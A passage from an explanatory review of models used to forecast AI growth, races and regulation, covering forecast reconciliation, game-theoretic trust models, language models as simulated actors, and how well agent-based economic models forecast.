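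The effect of a delay can also change during a run. Pessoa and colleagues define schedule pressure as the remaining effort divided by the product of the weeks left and the number of team members, with a maximum of 3. If a team of four has 400 units of work and 100 weeks left, the pressure is 1, and a week without progress raises it to only 1.01. With eight units and two weeks left, the pressure is also 1, but a week without progress doubles it. A week-old figure is therefore harmless early in the project but badly misleading at the end. A simulated laboratory with a licensing deadline might need shorter steps as the deadline approaches.

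The levels must also pass information in both directions. *Micro- and Macrosimulation of Freeway Traffic* simulates half of a road car by car and the other half with equations. If a jam grows backwards through the equation half and reaches the car-by-car half, the cars there must slow down, or they will drive into a section that has no room. *Open Traffic Models* (2019) tests whether congestion passes correctly between different kinds of traffic model. An AI modeller could add a chip shortage to the supply equation and check that the laboratories receive fewer chips. To test the other direction, the modeller could triple the laboratories' orders and check that the chip makers' backlog grows.

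### Aligning individuals to an outside total

Even if the accounts balance and the timing is right, the actors' combined total may differ from a separate forecast. This often happens in microsimulation models, which update records of individual people and are used by governments to study pensions and taxes. Modellers commonly respond with alignment, which means adjusting the individuals' probabilities until the simulated total matches the outside forecast.

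Suppose half of the simulated public has a 10% probability of supporting a pause in AI development, and the other half has an 80% probability. Expected support is 45%, but a trusted forecast puts it at 50%. One way to match the forecast is to multiply each probability by 50/45, which gives 11% and 89%, but this would push a person at 95% above 100%. Another way is to multiply everyone's odds by the same number. With a factor of 1.5, odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, or 14%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1, or 86%. Both methods bring expected support to 50%, but they change each group's probability by different amounts.

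Alignment can also remove the feedback that the modeller wants to study. If a simulated scandal halves everyone's odds of support and the program aligns the public again, support returns to 50%. The modeller should instead align a baseline run, save the factor of 1.5, and apply it unchanged in the run with the scandal. Support then falls to 41%. Forcing total compute back to its historical trend every quarter is the same mistake, because no simulated law could then affect the total.

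### Repeating both models until they agree

Another approach lets each level correct the other. A market model calculates the price of chips from total orders, the laboratories choose their orders at that price, and the two models repeat this until neither the price nor the orders change. The result is a fixed point, like the self-consistent expectations in Brock and Durlauf's model. *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems* recommends repeating a step when the models' outputs depend on one another at the same moment. If laboratories respond to last quarter's price instead, the modeller can build that delay into the model and avoid the repetition.

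The procedure may not converge. Suppose orders of 100,000 chips and a price of $25,000 are consistent with each other, and each $1,000 rise in price reduces orders by 4,000. If each additional 1,000 orders raises the price by $150, a first guess that is 10,000 orders too high adds $1,500 to the price. The next estimate is 6,000 orders too low, the one after is 3,600 too high, and the errors shrink toward zero. But if each additional 1,000 orders raises the price by $300, the errors grow from 10,000 to 12,000 and then to 14,400.

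A consistent answer still exists in that case, and the modeller can find it by moving only halfway to each new answer. The error then shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 to 100. A failure to converge may therefore be a fault of the procedure, and the modeller should not report it as an unstable market. In other cases no consistent answer exists, as with the regulator that acts whenever the forecast risk passes one half.

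Convergence does not prove that the answer is unique. When people conform strongly, public support for a pause can settle at either of two stable levels, so two teams with identical models could publish opposite forecasts because they started from different guesses. Modellers should start from several guesses and report every answer they find.

### Reconciling forecasts with least squares

Forecast reconciliation adjusts a set of finished forecasts so that they add up, or are "coherent". Retailers use it when separate teams forecast sales for each shop and for the whole company. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* proposed a statistical method for reconciling forecasts. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) reviews the large literature on the subject.

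Suppose one model predicts that two laboratories will have 100 units of compute in total, while models of the individual laboratories predict 60 and 50. The laboratories' forecasts add up to 110. If the reconciled forecasts are a and b, the least-squares method chooses them to minimise

(a + b − 100)² + (a − 60)² + (b − 50)²

At the minimum, 2a + b = 160 and a + 2b = 150, which gives a = 56.7, b = 46.7 and a total of 103.3. The total rises by a third of the 10-unit gap, and each laboratory's figure falls by the same amount.

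This equal split assumes that the three forecasts have independent errors with equal variances. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, give the general formula, known as minimum trace reconciliation:

ỹ = S(S′Σ⁻¹S)⁻¹S′Σ⁻¹ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of original forecasts (100, 60, 50), and ỹ is the reconciled list. S is a table with the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) that turns the laboratories' figures into the full list. Σ contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors; the covariances measure how far the errors move together. S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ means the inverse. If the original forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average, the formula gives the smallest total error variance of any linear method that keeps them unbiased.

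| Assumption about the errors | Total | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, independent | 103.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Each laboratory's variance is four times the total's, independent | 101.1 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| The total's variance is eight times each laboratory's, independent | 108.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| Equal variances, correlation of 0.5 between the laboratories | 102.5 | 56.3 | 46.3 |

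The formula adjusts a forecast more when it is less reliable. In the last row, the laboratories' errors tend to have the same sign, so they are less likely to cancel in the sum, and the formula attributes more of the discrepancy to the laboratory forecasts.

Li and colleagues show that the calculation is equivalent to combining several forecasts of each laboratory. The direct forecast for the first laboratory is 60. The other two forecasts imply an indirect one of 100 − 50 = 50. If the three original forecasts have equal variances, the indirect forecast has twice the variance of the direct one because it contains two errors, so it gets half the weight. The combined forecast is two thirds of 60 plus one third of 50, or 56.7.

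Studies in other fields provide good evidence that reconciliation improves forecasts. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites many that found large improvements. In one study of Australian tourism, reconciliation beat both adding up local forecasts and dividing up a national one. But AI forecasters have far fewer past errors from which to estimate Σ. For a total and five laboratories, Σ has 21 separate entries, and two years of quarterly forecasts would provide only eight errors for each series.

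### When the numbers add up but are still wrong

Suppose the forecast of 100 comes from a model with a firm limit on electricity, and the laboratory models leave that limit out. If the limit is real, total compute cannot exceed 100, so the reconciled total of 103.3 is impossible. If there is no such limit and the laboratory models are otherwise right, the total will be 110, and 103.3 is too low.

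The laboratories' figures have no causal basis either. If the limit is real and grid operators ration power in proportion to demand, the laboratories get 54.5 and 45.5 units. If the first laboratory has priority instead, they get 60 and 40. The formula contains no rationing rule, so it cannot be used to determine which outcome would occur.

Reconciliation can also suggest rivalries that do not exist. If news of a contract raises the forecast for the second laboratory from 50 to 56, the reconciled forecast for the first falls by two units, although nothing has happened to it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for a shop manager whose forecast for bottled water changes because of sales in an unrelated category. Such changes may be justified as statistical inference, but they are not evidence that one laboratory's growth takes chips away from the other.

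The strongest argument for reconciling anyway is that it can reduce error even when one model is wrong. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) reports simulations in which advanced reconciliation methods softened the effects of badly specified models. In the example, if the laboratory models are exactly right, the true figures are 110, 60 and 50. Reconciliation reduces the error in the total from 10 to 6.7 but adds an error of 3.3 to each laboratory's forecast, so the sum of squared errors falls from 100 to 67. Someone who only needs three figures that are close on average should accept this, but it replaces two correct forecasts with wrong ones, which is a problem for someone trying to learn how the industry works.

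Robust methods limit the damage from a single bad forecast. Wang and colleagues let the formula penalise absolute deviations instead of squared ones, so an extreme forecast has less influence on the rest. But this needs more than three forecasts. In the example, every way of dividing the gap of 10 among the three gives the same total absolute deviation, so the method cannot identify the bad forecast. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes another approach, which leaves poor forecasts out of the reconciliation but requires the forecaster to know which ones are poor.

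The gap between the two forecasts is evidence about whether either model is wrong, and forcing them to agree erases it. If each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 units, a gap of at least 10 would occur almost half the time, and reconciliation is reasonable. If the standard deviation is 2, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 2,500 times, so at least one of the models is probably wrong. A smaller gap that has the same sign every quarter also suggests a missing constraint or response. Forecasters should examine the gap before reconciling the forecasts, and publish the originals next to any reconciled ones.

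Radosavljevic and colleagues go further and use one model's results to decide what to investigate with the other. Their simulation of farming unexpectedly produced more income inequality when innovation came from within the farming system than when it came from outside. They investigated this result with their equations for poverty traps instead of adjusting it to fit a total. For the two laboratories, a similar inquiry would begin by adding the electricity limit to the laboratory models. If their total then falls from 110 to 100, the missing limit explains the whole disagreement.

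## AI models that contain parts of the loop

Researchers have built models of AI growth, AI races and AI regulation that contain some of the links between actors, totals and laws. Growth models usually have detailed totals but few actors, while regulation models usually have actors but no compute. In a few simulations, actors affect totals or laws and are affected by them in turn. Most of these models use little data, so readers have to work out which results were guaranteed by the modeller's assumptions.

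### One planner and two economies

Epoch AI's *GATE* has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second models automation, using the effective compute for training and inference to calculate the share of work tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each. The third is a standard growth model in which people, AI and capital produce output. Some of that output pays for more AI, which completes the loop.

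One benevolent planner makes every decision in the model, choosing saving and investment to maximise the discounted value of a typical household's consumption. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. But the planner has no rivals, so the model may predict too little investment during a race. If three laboratories each buy extra chips only to keep up with the others, a planner who owned all three would not buy them. The model may also predict too much investment, because the planner values research that benefits everybody, while a company values only its own profit. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research as a company would.

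In the basic version, the planner also knows the future. A second optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. Workers who lose their tasks to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. *GATE* has no variable for trust, and a user can represent a new law only by changing the parameters. Faster growth is possible in the model because its equations feed output back into AI investment. The parameters the user picks, such as the amount of compute that full automation requires, determine how much faster growth becomes and when.

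The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a world of two economies that compete in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it assumes can replace human labour perfectly. The model's variables are the gaps between leader and follower in technology, deployment, hardware and, in some versions, other capital. Better technology leads to wider deployment, which provides experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. Imitation by the follower and the difficulty of installing capital quickly counteract this feedback.

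A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how these forces compete. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead in both technology and deployment. Each year, each gap keeps 80% of its size and adds a fraction of the other gap. If that fraction is 0.1, both gaps shrink by 10% a year and reach 3.5% after ten years. If it is 0.3, both grow by 10% a year and reach 26%. The size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether the gaps grow or shrink, because the equations are linear with constant parameters, as they are in Sytsma's model.

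Nobody knows the true parameters, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). In some the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into overwhelming dominance. Experience from deployment or reinvested income could be enough to produce dominance, even without self-improving AI. The follower's efforts to catch up worked much better while the gap was small. They could delay or prevent dominance that came from deployment and investment, but did little once AI had begun improving itself.

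The share of simulations that end in dominance depends on the parameter ranges chosen, so it is not a probability of dominance. Sytsma presents the results as patterns under idealised conditions, in which nobody misuses AGI or loses control of it. Sytsma advises governments to watch for a shift from convergence to divergence, but the strength of each feedback stays constant during a run, so the model cannot explain what would cause such a shift. Savings rates are also fixed, so an economy that falls behind cannot respond by saving more.

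Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, describe their comparison of China and the United States as a multi-agent simulation. It has no individual actors, only a production function for each country. The number of AI agents grows by a fixed amount each year, and network effects raise output by the fraction

η(A/N)²

where A is the number of AI agents and N the number of workers. With η = 0.04, the American gain rises from 0.31% to 0.87% in twenty years, and anyone can reproduce those figures by putting the assumed values of A into the formula. The paper derives a value of 0.07 for η from a study of LinkedIn, then runs this simulation with 0.04. Its forecast that China may catch up is similarly built in, because the scenarios speed up China's growth in AI agents and raise its AI efficiency while American efficiency stays constant. The model is therefore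 weak evidence about competition between the two countries.

### When users' trust makes regulation effective

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, which in this model means using it. Developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators either enforce safety rules or don't. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy more successful members of their own population, so they don't need to be fully rational or well informed.

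The table shows what each party gets when the user adopts the system, using Alalawi and colleagues' values for cheap regulation and a risky product.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

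A safe product costs the developer an extra 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe one is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes someone. If the user doesn't use the product, nobody earns anything, but safe developers and regulators that enforce still pay their costs.

Under the model's payoffs, enforcement costs the regulator money and brings it nothing in return, so the regulator is better off not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Enforcement dies out, developers switch to unsafe products and users leave. Heavier penalties don't help, because no regulator is left to impose them. If the unsafe product were still somewhat useful, with a payoff of 0.8 instead of −0.4, everybody would end up using unsafe AI.

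In one of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues try, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. A reward of 2 raises the payoff from enforcing against an unsafe developer from 3 to 5, but enforcing against a safe one still wastes money. When all users adopt the system, regulators do better by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The result is a cycle in which regulators enforce less as products become safer, developers then return to unsafe products, and enforcement becomes profitable again.

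Once all users adopt, Alalawi and colleagues' equations for infinitely large populations produce cycles that neither grow nor shrink, so a society that starts with large swings keeps them. Alalawi and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle, but that would mean that different starting points lead to the same cycle.

In the other remedy, users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only where the regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which depends on adoption. Enforcement pays when

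b_R x + (b_fo − v) x (1 − y) > c_R

Here x is the share of users who trust conditionally (the rest never adopt), and y is the share of developers who are safe. The regulator's funding per adoption is b_R, the reward for catching an unsafe developer is b_fo, the cost of punishing one is v, and the cost of enforcement is c_R. If all users trust conditionally and all developers are safe, the condition for enforcement simplifies to b_R > c_R. Since b_R is 4, regulators keep enforcing when c_R is 0.5 but not when it is 5.

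Simulations with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators match this calculation. When enforcement cost 0.5, conditional trust led to adoption, safe products and enforcement at every level of reward. When it cost 5, conditional trust was not enough and could even make users worse off, because they gave up unsafe but useful products without getting safe ones. At that cost, regulators enforce against a population of unsafe developers only if the reward exceeds 1.5, and they stop once most developers are safe.

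In this model, users' trust makes regulation effective if users can tell good regulators from bad ones and regulators lose more from low adoption than they save by doing nothing. The second condition is questionable for a real agency with a fixed budget from the legislature. The model also leaves out compute and the race between developers, and the law can't change because the payoffs stay constant throughout a run. Because members of each population mix evenly, the shares x, y and z (the share of regulators who enforce) have closure, and individual actors add only random variation.

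*Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust differently, as checking less often on what an AI system or its creator does. Users and creators interact repeatedly, and creators adapt their strategies to get as much as they can from users. If users stop checking, creators can shift growing risks onto them. Here too, trust works only while users still check sometimes, and cheaper monitoring helps both sides. But rising trust in a poll would be bad news if it meant people had stopped checking.

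A shared total can also link competing developers. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), fees from joint projects pay for safety research. This research makes deployment less risky for every laboratory, provided it does not also speed up the race.

### Two simulations with influence both ways

*Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates one government, 2,000 users and six firms that build language models. The firms represent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, and follow programmed rules. Each firm has stocks of algorithms, data and compute, and decides how much to restrict access to its models. Users choose a firm based on its technology, price, safety and number of other users. A firm with more users collects more data, which improves its technology and attracts more users. Open firms also learn more from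 the algorithms that other firms share.

The government follows one of five policies throughout each run. Zhang and Zhang ran the model 100 times under each policy, with 20 steps per run, and compared the policies on a single index of social welfare.

| Policy | Average welfare | Change from no policy |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40,005 | |
| Subsidies for open models | 41,016 | +2.5% |
| Tax on harmful side effects | 44,461 | +11.1% |
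| Market share limit of 35% | 40,559 | +1.4% |
| Combination | 45,275 | +13.2% |

Zhang and Zhang conclude that several market failures need a combination of policies, but a tax on harmful side effects alone achieves 85% of the combined gain. The welfare index counts those side effects as a loss, so the tax's score depends partly on the index's weights. The government would need separate evidence for those weights before it could use the policy ranking.

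The weak effect of the market share limit also seems to come from the set-up. OpenAI starts with exactly 35% of the market, which is already within the limit. Without any policy, the sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, averages 0.190. With six firms, that value means the largest has less than about 31%. The limit would then almost never apply, so the simulation provides little evidence about antitrust policy in a more concentrated market.

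The statistical results look extremely strong because they measure only the randomness inside the program, which is small. Under the combined policy, the standard deviation of welfare between runs was 73 points, less than 0.2% of the average, so even a trivial difference between policies would be statistically significant. Zhang and Zhang call their calibration "stylized", meaning that they matched rough magnitudes and directions, and they did not test the model's forecasts against later events. They also propose, but do not simulate, a government that intervenes automatically when a measure of openness and social benefit falls below a threshold, which would make the policy endogenous.

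*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) gives trust a much stronger role. In its model, a government agency that funds research can use AI to review grant proposals. The two main American agencies currently prohibit this, so the scenario is hypothetical. Scientists can review as normal, refuse to review, flood the agency with proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public accept AI review, reject it or sue. As in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, people tend to copy others who are doing better. The agency uses more AI when proposals outnumber available reviews, but its technology, its budget and any lawsuits limit how much it can use.

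Two of the macro variables measure the legitimacy of the agency and of its AI reviews. Public acceptance raises legitimacy, while rejection and political interference lower it. Emergency pay for reviewers also lowers it, because the public sees the money as a bribe. Higher legitimacy makes people more willing to accept AI review and scientists more willing to take part. Trust, AI adoption and the budget therefore depend on what the actors do and affect what they do next.

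In the baseline run, every scientist eventually floods the agency, and the number of proposals rises to 2.5 times its normal level. Human reviewers can handle 1.0. AI use stops at a ceiling of 0.85, and each unit of it adds 0.7, so capacity is

1.0 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1.595

This leaves 0.905 unreviewed. Once everyone floods the agency, the assumed ceiling guarantees a backlog regardless of public opinion. Ray also tested versions in which AI was productive enough to clear the backlog, but when scientists resisted, budget strain still kept the agency from using as much AI as it needed.

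The results for legitimacy depend less directly on one assumption. In the baseline, legitimacy falls to zero. If each unit of public acceptance repairs the legitimacy of AI review about twice as fast, legitimacy recovers completely, but the backlog stays the same. The outcome also depends on how many scientists initially refuse to review. Legitimacy recovers when 7% refuse and collapses when 20% do. When 45% refuse, refusal spreads to nearly everyone and drains the budget.

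Ray treats the level of political interference as a constant that the modeller sets, although it largely determines whether the agency's legitimacy survives or collapses. The boundary between the two outcomes is near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline value is 0.55. A small error in this unmeasured quantity could therefore reverse the forecast. Real politicians might also interfere more when an agency loses public support, a feedback the model leaves out.

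The model's probabilities also depend on how the program represents chance. Ray ran the simulation 100 times from the same baseline, with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public. When each person revised their choice separately, legitimacy recovered in 38 runs and collapsed in 62, and the backlog remained in all 100. When the program redrew the whole population's choices at every step, roughly half the agencies recovered fully, and about one in six kept processing grants after losing public trust. A forecaster who reported a 38% chance of recovering legitimacy would therefore be presenting a result of the algorithm as a fact about the agency.

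### Language models as actors

The actors in all these simulations follow rules that the modeller wrote. A language model can instead read a description of an actor's situation and decide what the actor does. This is attractive for modelling regime changes that give actors a new option, such as applying for a licence, because a language model can read the law and choose a response for each laboratory. It can also give reasons, negotiate and respond to events that the modeller did not foresee.

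*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on the game of users, developers and regulators. Three copies of a language model played the roles. Each received a prompt with its role and payoffs, and chose without communicating with the others. All three players were OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others.

With conditional trust and a single round, the GPT-4o players mostly trusted, complied and enforced, even when enforcement was expensive. The Mistral players mostly did the opposite, even when enforcement was cheap. The original game predicts cooperation when enforcement is cheap and little of it when enforcement is expensive, so GPT-4o matched the theory only in the cheap case and Mistral only in the expensive one. Conditional trust would therefore appear to help regulation in a study that tested only GPT-4o, and to harm it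 in one that tested only Mistral Large.

In games of ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began by cooperating and then did so less and less, while cooperation among the Mistral players fell at first and recovered after a few rounds. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a short personality, such as a user who avoids new AI systems or a regulator who lets developers regulate themselves. They tested this with cheap enforcement and a risky product, a setting in which GPT-4o's players had mostly cooperated. With a personality added, the outcome was usually no trust, unsafe products and no enforcement.

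Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models may combine the payoffs with attitudes from their training data, such as the public's limited trust in AI. That could be an advantage, since real people also bring such attitudes to a decision. But arithmetic errors could also explain some of the departures from game theory, and a modeller cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

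A prototype from 2026 applies the method to an AI race between the United States and China. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play the company that built them. The laboratories buy compute from a national pool, enlarge the pool by expanding infrastructure, and lobby their governments. The size of the pool limits their later purchases. Panels of language models check the laboratories' actions, grade their behaviour and adjust national attitudes, such as tolerance for risk, by up to five points a year on a 100-point scale.

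Laboratories and states therefore influence each other. But the simulation has no public whose trust can fall, and events such as a partial nationalisation of compute happen on dates set in advance. The test runs covered only three simulated years. Strategies also depended on the scoring rule, with players buying more compute when resources counted for more and showing restraint when good behaviour did. The runs may show how models respond to a scoring rule, but they are poor evidence about what the companies would do.

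The prototype also has a problem with shared biases, because Claude, GPT and Gemini models serve both as players and on the panels that judge them. Claude improved most over the test runs, but every panel included a Claude model. Simulated publics have the same problem because copies of one model make some of the same errors, so a large simulated poll could look very precise and still be badly wrong. If the correlation between any two citizens' errors is 0.25, the standard deviation of the average error across all citizens cannot fall below half that of a single citizen's error, however many citizens are simulated.

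Forecasters have even less reason to trust a language model that plays an institution. A laboratory's decision to pause training involves executives, engineers, investors, lawyers and contracts, which may conflict. A single model answering for the laboratory may produce a plausible statement, but it leaves out this process. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn that similar behaviour in humans and AI need not come from equivalent thinking. A model that matches the laboratory's behaviour in familiar situations may therefore diverge from it after an unprecedented law or incident, when a forecaster most needs the simulation.

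A fair test would use real decisions that are absent from the model's training data. For example, a researcher could describe OpenAI's situation after the Hugging Face breach to a language model trained before July 2026, ask which activities the company would pause and for how long, and compare the answer with what the company did. Neither Buscemi and colleagues' experiment nor the prototype includes such a comparison. Until many such comparisons exist, the safest use of language models is to suggest responses that the modeller had not considered. If language models serve as actors, the modeller should repeat each run with several models and wordings, and treat disagreement between the results as part of the forecast's uncertainty.

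### Compute, trust and endogenous regimes together

The table compares the models. Its last column gives each main result together with the assumption that does most to produce it.

| Model | Actors | Totals that affect later behaviour | Regimes | Data | Main result and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | One planner | Output, effective compute | The user changes parameters | Plausible parameter ranges | AI and growth can reinforce each other, because output funds AI |
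| Sytsma | Two economies | Gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and capital | Constant in each run | Wide parameter ranges | Leads shrink or compound, depending on the strength of each feedback |
| Qian and Liu | None | None | None | National statistics and rough proxies | China may catch up, because its AI inputs improve by assumption |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Users, developers, regulators | Shares who trust, comply and enforce | Constant payoffs | Illustrative values | Conditional trust works if enforcement is cheap, because adoption funds regulators |
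| Buscemi and colleagues | Three language models | None, but players see past choices in repeated games | Constant payoffs | The same illustrative values | The effect of conditional trust depends on the language model |
| Zhang and Zhang | Six firms, 2,000 users, one government | Each firm's user numbers, shared knowledge | One policy in each run | Rough match to the 2024 market | A combination of policies works best, mostly because of the tax |
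| Ray | Scientists, public, one agency | Legitimacy, AI use, workload, budget | Constant political interference, but lawsuits can reduce AI use | Illustrative values | Trust can recover while a backlog remains, because separate conditions govern them |
| Prototype of the US–China race | Four laboratories, two states | National compute and attitudes | Scheduled events | Public figures and language models' estimates | Strategies vary with the scoring rule |

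None of the models described here combines compute, trust and endogenous regimes. *GATE* has the most detailed account of compute but no trust and no legislature. In Ray's model, trust both responds to actors and affects them, but the agency's use of AI is never limited by a shortage of chips, and no law changes. The prototype has compute, and attitudes that lobbying can shift, but its major political changes follow a schedule. Lai and colleagues' model of trust and controversy has no compute or laws. The example of three laboratories contains all three, but its numbers are invented.

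Han and colleagues list several of the missing pieces as open research problems: how to model laws that evolve together with AI, people with very different expectations of it, and interactions at several levels, between individuals and between organisations. They also ask how to connect short experiments with changes that take years. Alalawi and colleagues' model has the same problem, because the rate at which its users copy one another is not tied to calendar time.

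Joining two existing models would take more than passing numbers between them. Ray's baseline run takes 20,000 steps to settle, and a step has no fixed length in days, so a modeller could not say how much compute the world would gain in the meantime. GATE's planner knows the future, so if a law restricted compute whenever trust fell, the planner would foresee the law and change investment years earlier, whereas real laboratories might be caught by surprise. The modeller would have to replace the planner with separate laboratories that have limited foresight, then re-estimate how investment responds to AI progress.

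## Do such models forecast well?

The AI models described so far have almost no forecasting record, so the best evidence comes from economics. In calm years, agent-based models of whole economies now forecast gross domestic product (GDP) about as well as simple statistical methods. There is much less evidence that they can forecast crises or the effects of new policies, which is what someone forecasting AI would most want from them.

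### A simulation of Austria

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates the Austrian economy with a separate record for each of its 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses. Firms in 62 industries hire workers, borrow from a bank and buy one another's products. Buyers pick sellers partly at random, but are more likely to pick cheaper and larger firms. As in Bergmann's model, every payment leaves one account and enters another, and the program calculates GDP from these transactions.

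The totals also influence the actors. Each quarter, firms and households fit a simple trend to past total output and prices, and use it to predict growth and inflation. Firms base their production and prices partly on these predictions, and their decisions add up to the next output total.

Poledna and colleagues matched the model to Austrian data at 39 successive quarters, from the start of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019. From each starting point, they ran it 500 times for up to 12 quarters and averaged the results. They compared these forecasts with four standard methods:

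- An autoregression (AR) predicts a series from its own previous value, so it needs only two coefficients.
- A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each series from the previous values of all of them. Last quarter's exports can then help to predict this quarter's GDP. With eight series, the VAR has 72 coefficients.
- A vector error correction model (VECM) adds long-run relationships to a VAR. If GDP and exports usually rise together, for example, it expects a gap between them to close.
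- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is the standard type at central banks. Its households and firms plan optimally, and they know how the simulated economy works.

The table gives each method's root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. GDP errors are roughly percentages of GDP, and inflation errors are percentage points per quarter. Some figures were converted from published percentage differences.

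| Method | GDP, 1 quarter ahead | GDP, 4 quarters | GDP, 12 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | Inflation, 4 quarters | Inflation, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.32 | 2.96 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

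Three years ahead, the agent-based model's GDP error is about half the VAR's. This is mostly because the VAR forecasts poorly at that horizon, since the two-coefficient AR does slightly better than the agent-based model. The VECM, which contains no firms or households, has the lowest GDP error at every horizon.

Even the large gap between the agent-based model and the VAR is not statistically significant. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur about half the time. The 39 quarters contain only three non-overlapping three-year periods, which is too few to rank the methods or to show that they are equally good.

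The agent-based model's results against the DSGE model are also mixed. The two models have similar errors for GDP. The DSGE model has lower errors for household consumption, but its errors for short-term interest rates are between 2.5 and just over 3 times those of the AR model. Poledna and colleagues say they did not aim to show that agent-based models forecast better, and that recent research could improve the DSGE model.

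The agent-based model and the AR have nearly identical errors, probably because the simulated firms use an AR to form their own expectations. Poledna and colleagues point out that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If firms expect steady growth and have enough workers, materials and credit, they produce enough to make it happen. In calm years, half a million simulated firms may therefore do little more than extend the past trend.

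The detail does allow forecasts for separate industries, but their accuracy varies. In construction, the model's errors were 8–24% lower than the VAR's. In real estate, its three-year error was 3.7 times the VAR's. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate error to the way statisticians estimate rents for the national accounts, a method the model does not represent. A model of AI could likewise predict total compute well but get one laboratory's share badly wrong.

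### Successors in other countries

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, report much larger gains. They added a housing market, more realistic households and several banks, and let one simulated actor represent a thousand real ones. They tested the model in 38 countries, from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. In forecasts three years ahead, its errors were about 62% lower than an AR's for GDP and 63% lower for inflation. Their version of Poledna and colleagues' model had a GDP error 10% higher than the AR's, and the new model beat it in 33 of the 38 countries.

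These percentages are not comparable with those for Austria, because Wiese and colleagues scored individual runs instead of their average. Suppose growth is 2%, and two models both predict 2% on average. If one model's runs typically miss by 1 percentage point and the other's by 0.2, the second model's error is one-fifth as large, although the averaged forecasts are identical. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from runs that vary less.

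Wiese and colleagues also report the median error over all countries and starting dates, which a few disastrous forecasts barely affect. In a second comparison, based on how probable each model made the actual data, their model does better than the Austrian one in about 65% of cases, which suggests a real but smaller advantage.

The fitted model also contains less individual behaviour than its design allows. Wiese and colleagues included three switches that let firms respond to their own circumstances, one for growth forecasts and two for prices. The fitting procedure turned off all three in every country, leaving firms to follow forecasts for their industry and for prices in general. Because each switch could only be fully on or off, a weaker response might still have helped, but more realistic actors clearly do not guarantee better forecasts of totals.

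Those three features come from CANVAS, the Bank of Canada's version of the Austrian model. Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) explain in *BeforeIT.jl* that firms in CANVAS adjust their production and prices to demand for their own goods, and that the central bank keeps re-estimating its rule for setting interest rates. The Bank of Canada has used the model in its analysis of monetary policy, so it finds the model useful, but a model can be useful for comparing policies without being the best forecaster.

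### Calm years, crises and hindsight

The difference between calm years and crises is easy to see in a much smaller model. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) simulates about 2,000 workers, who form their own firms. Each forecast of the next year's growth relies mainly on one input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others.

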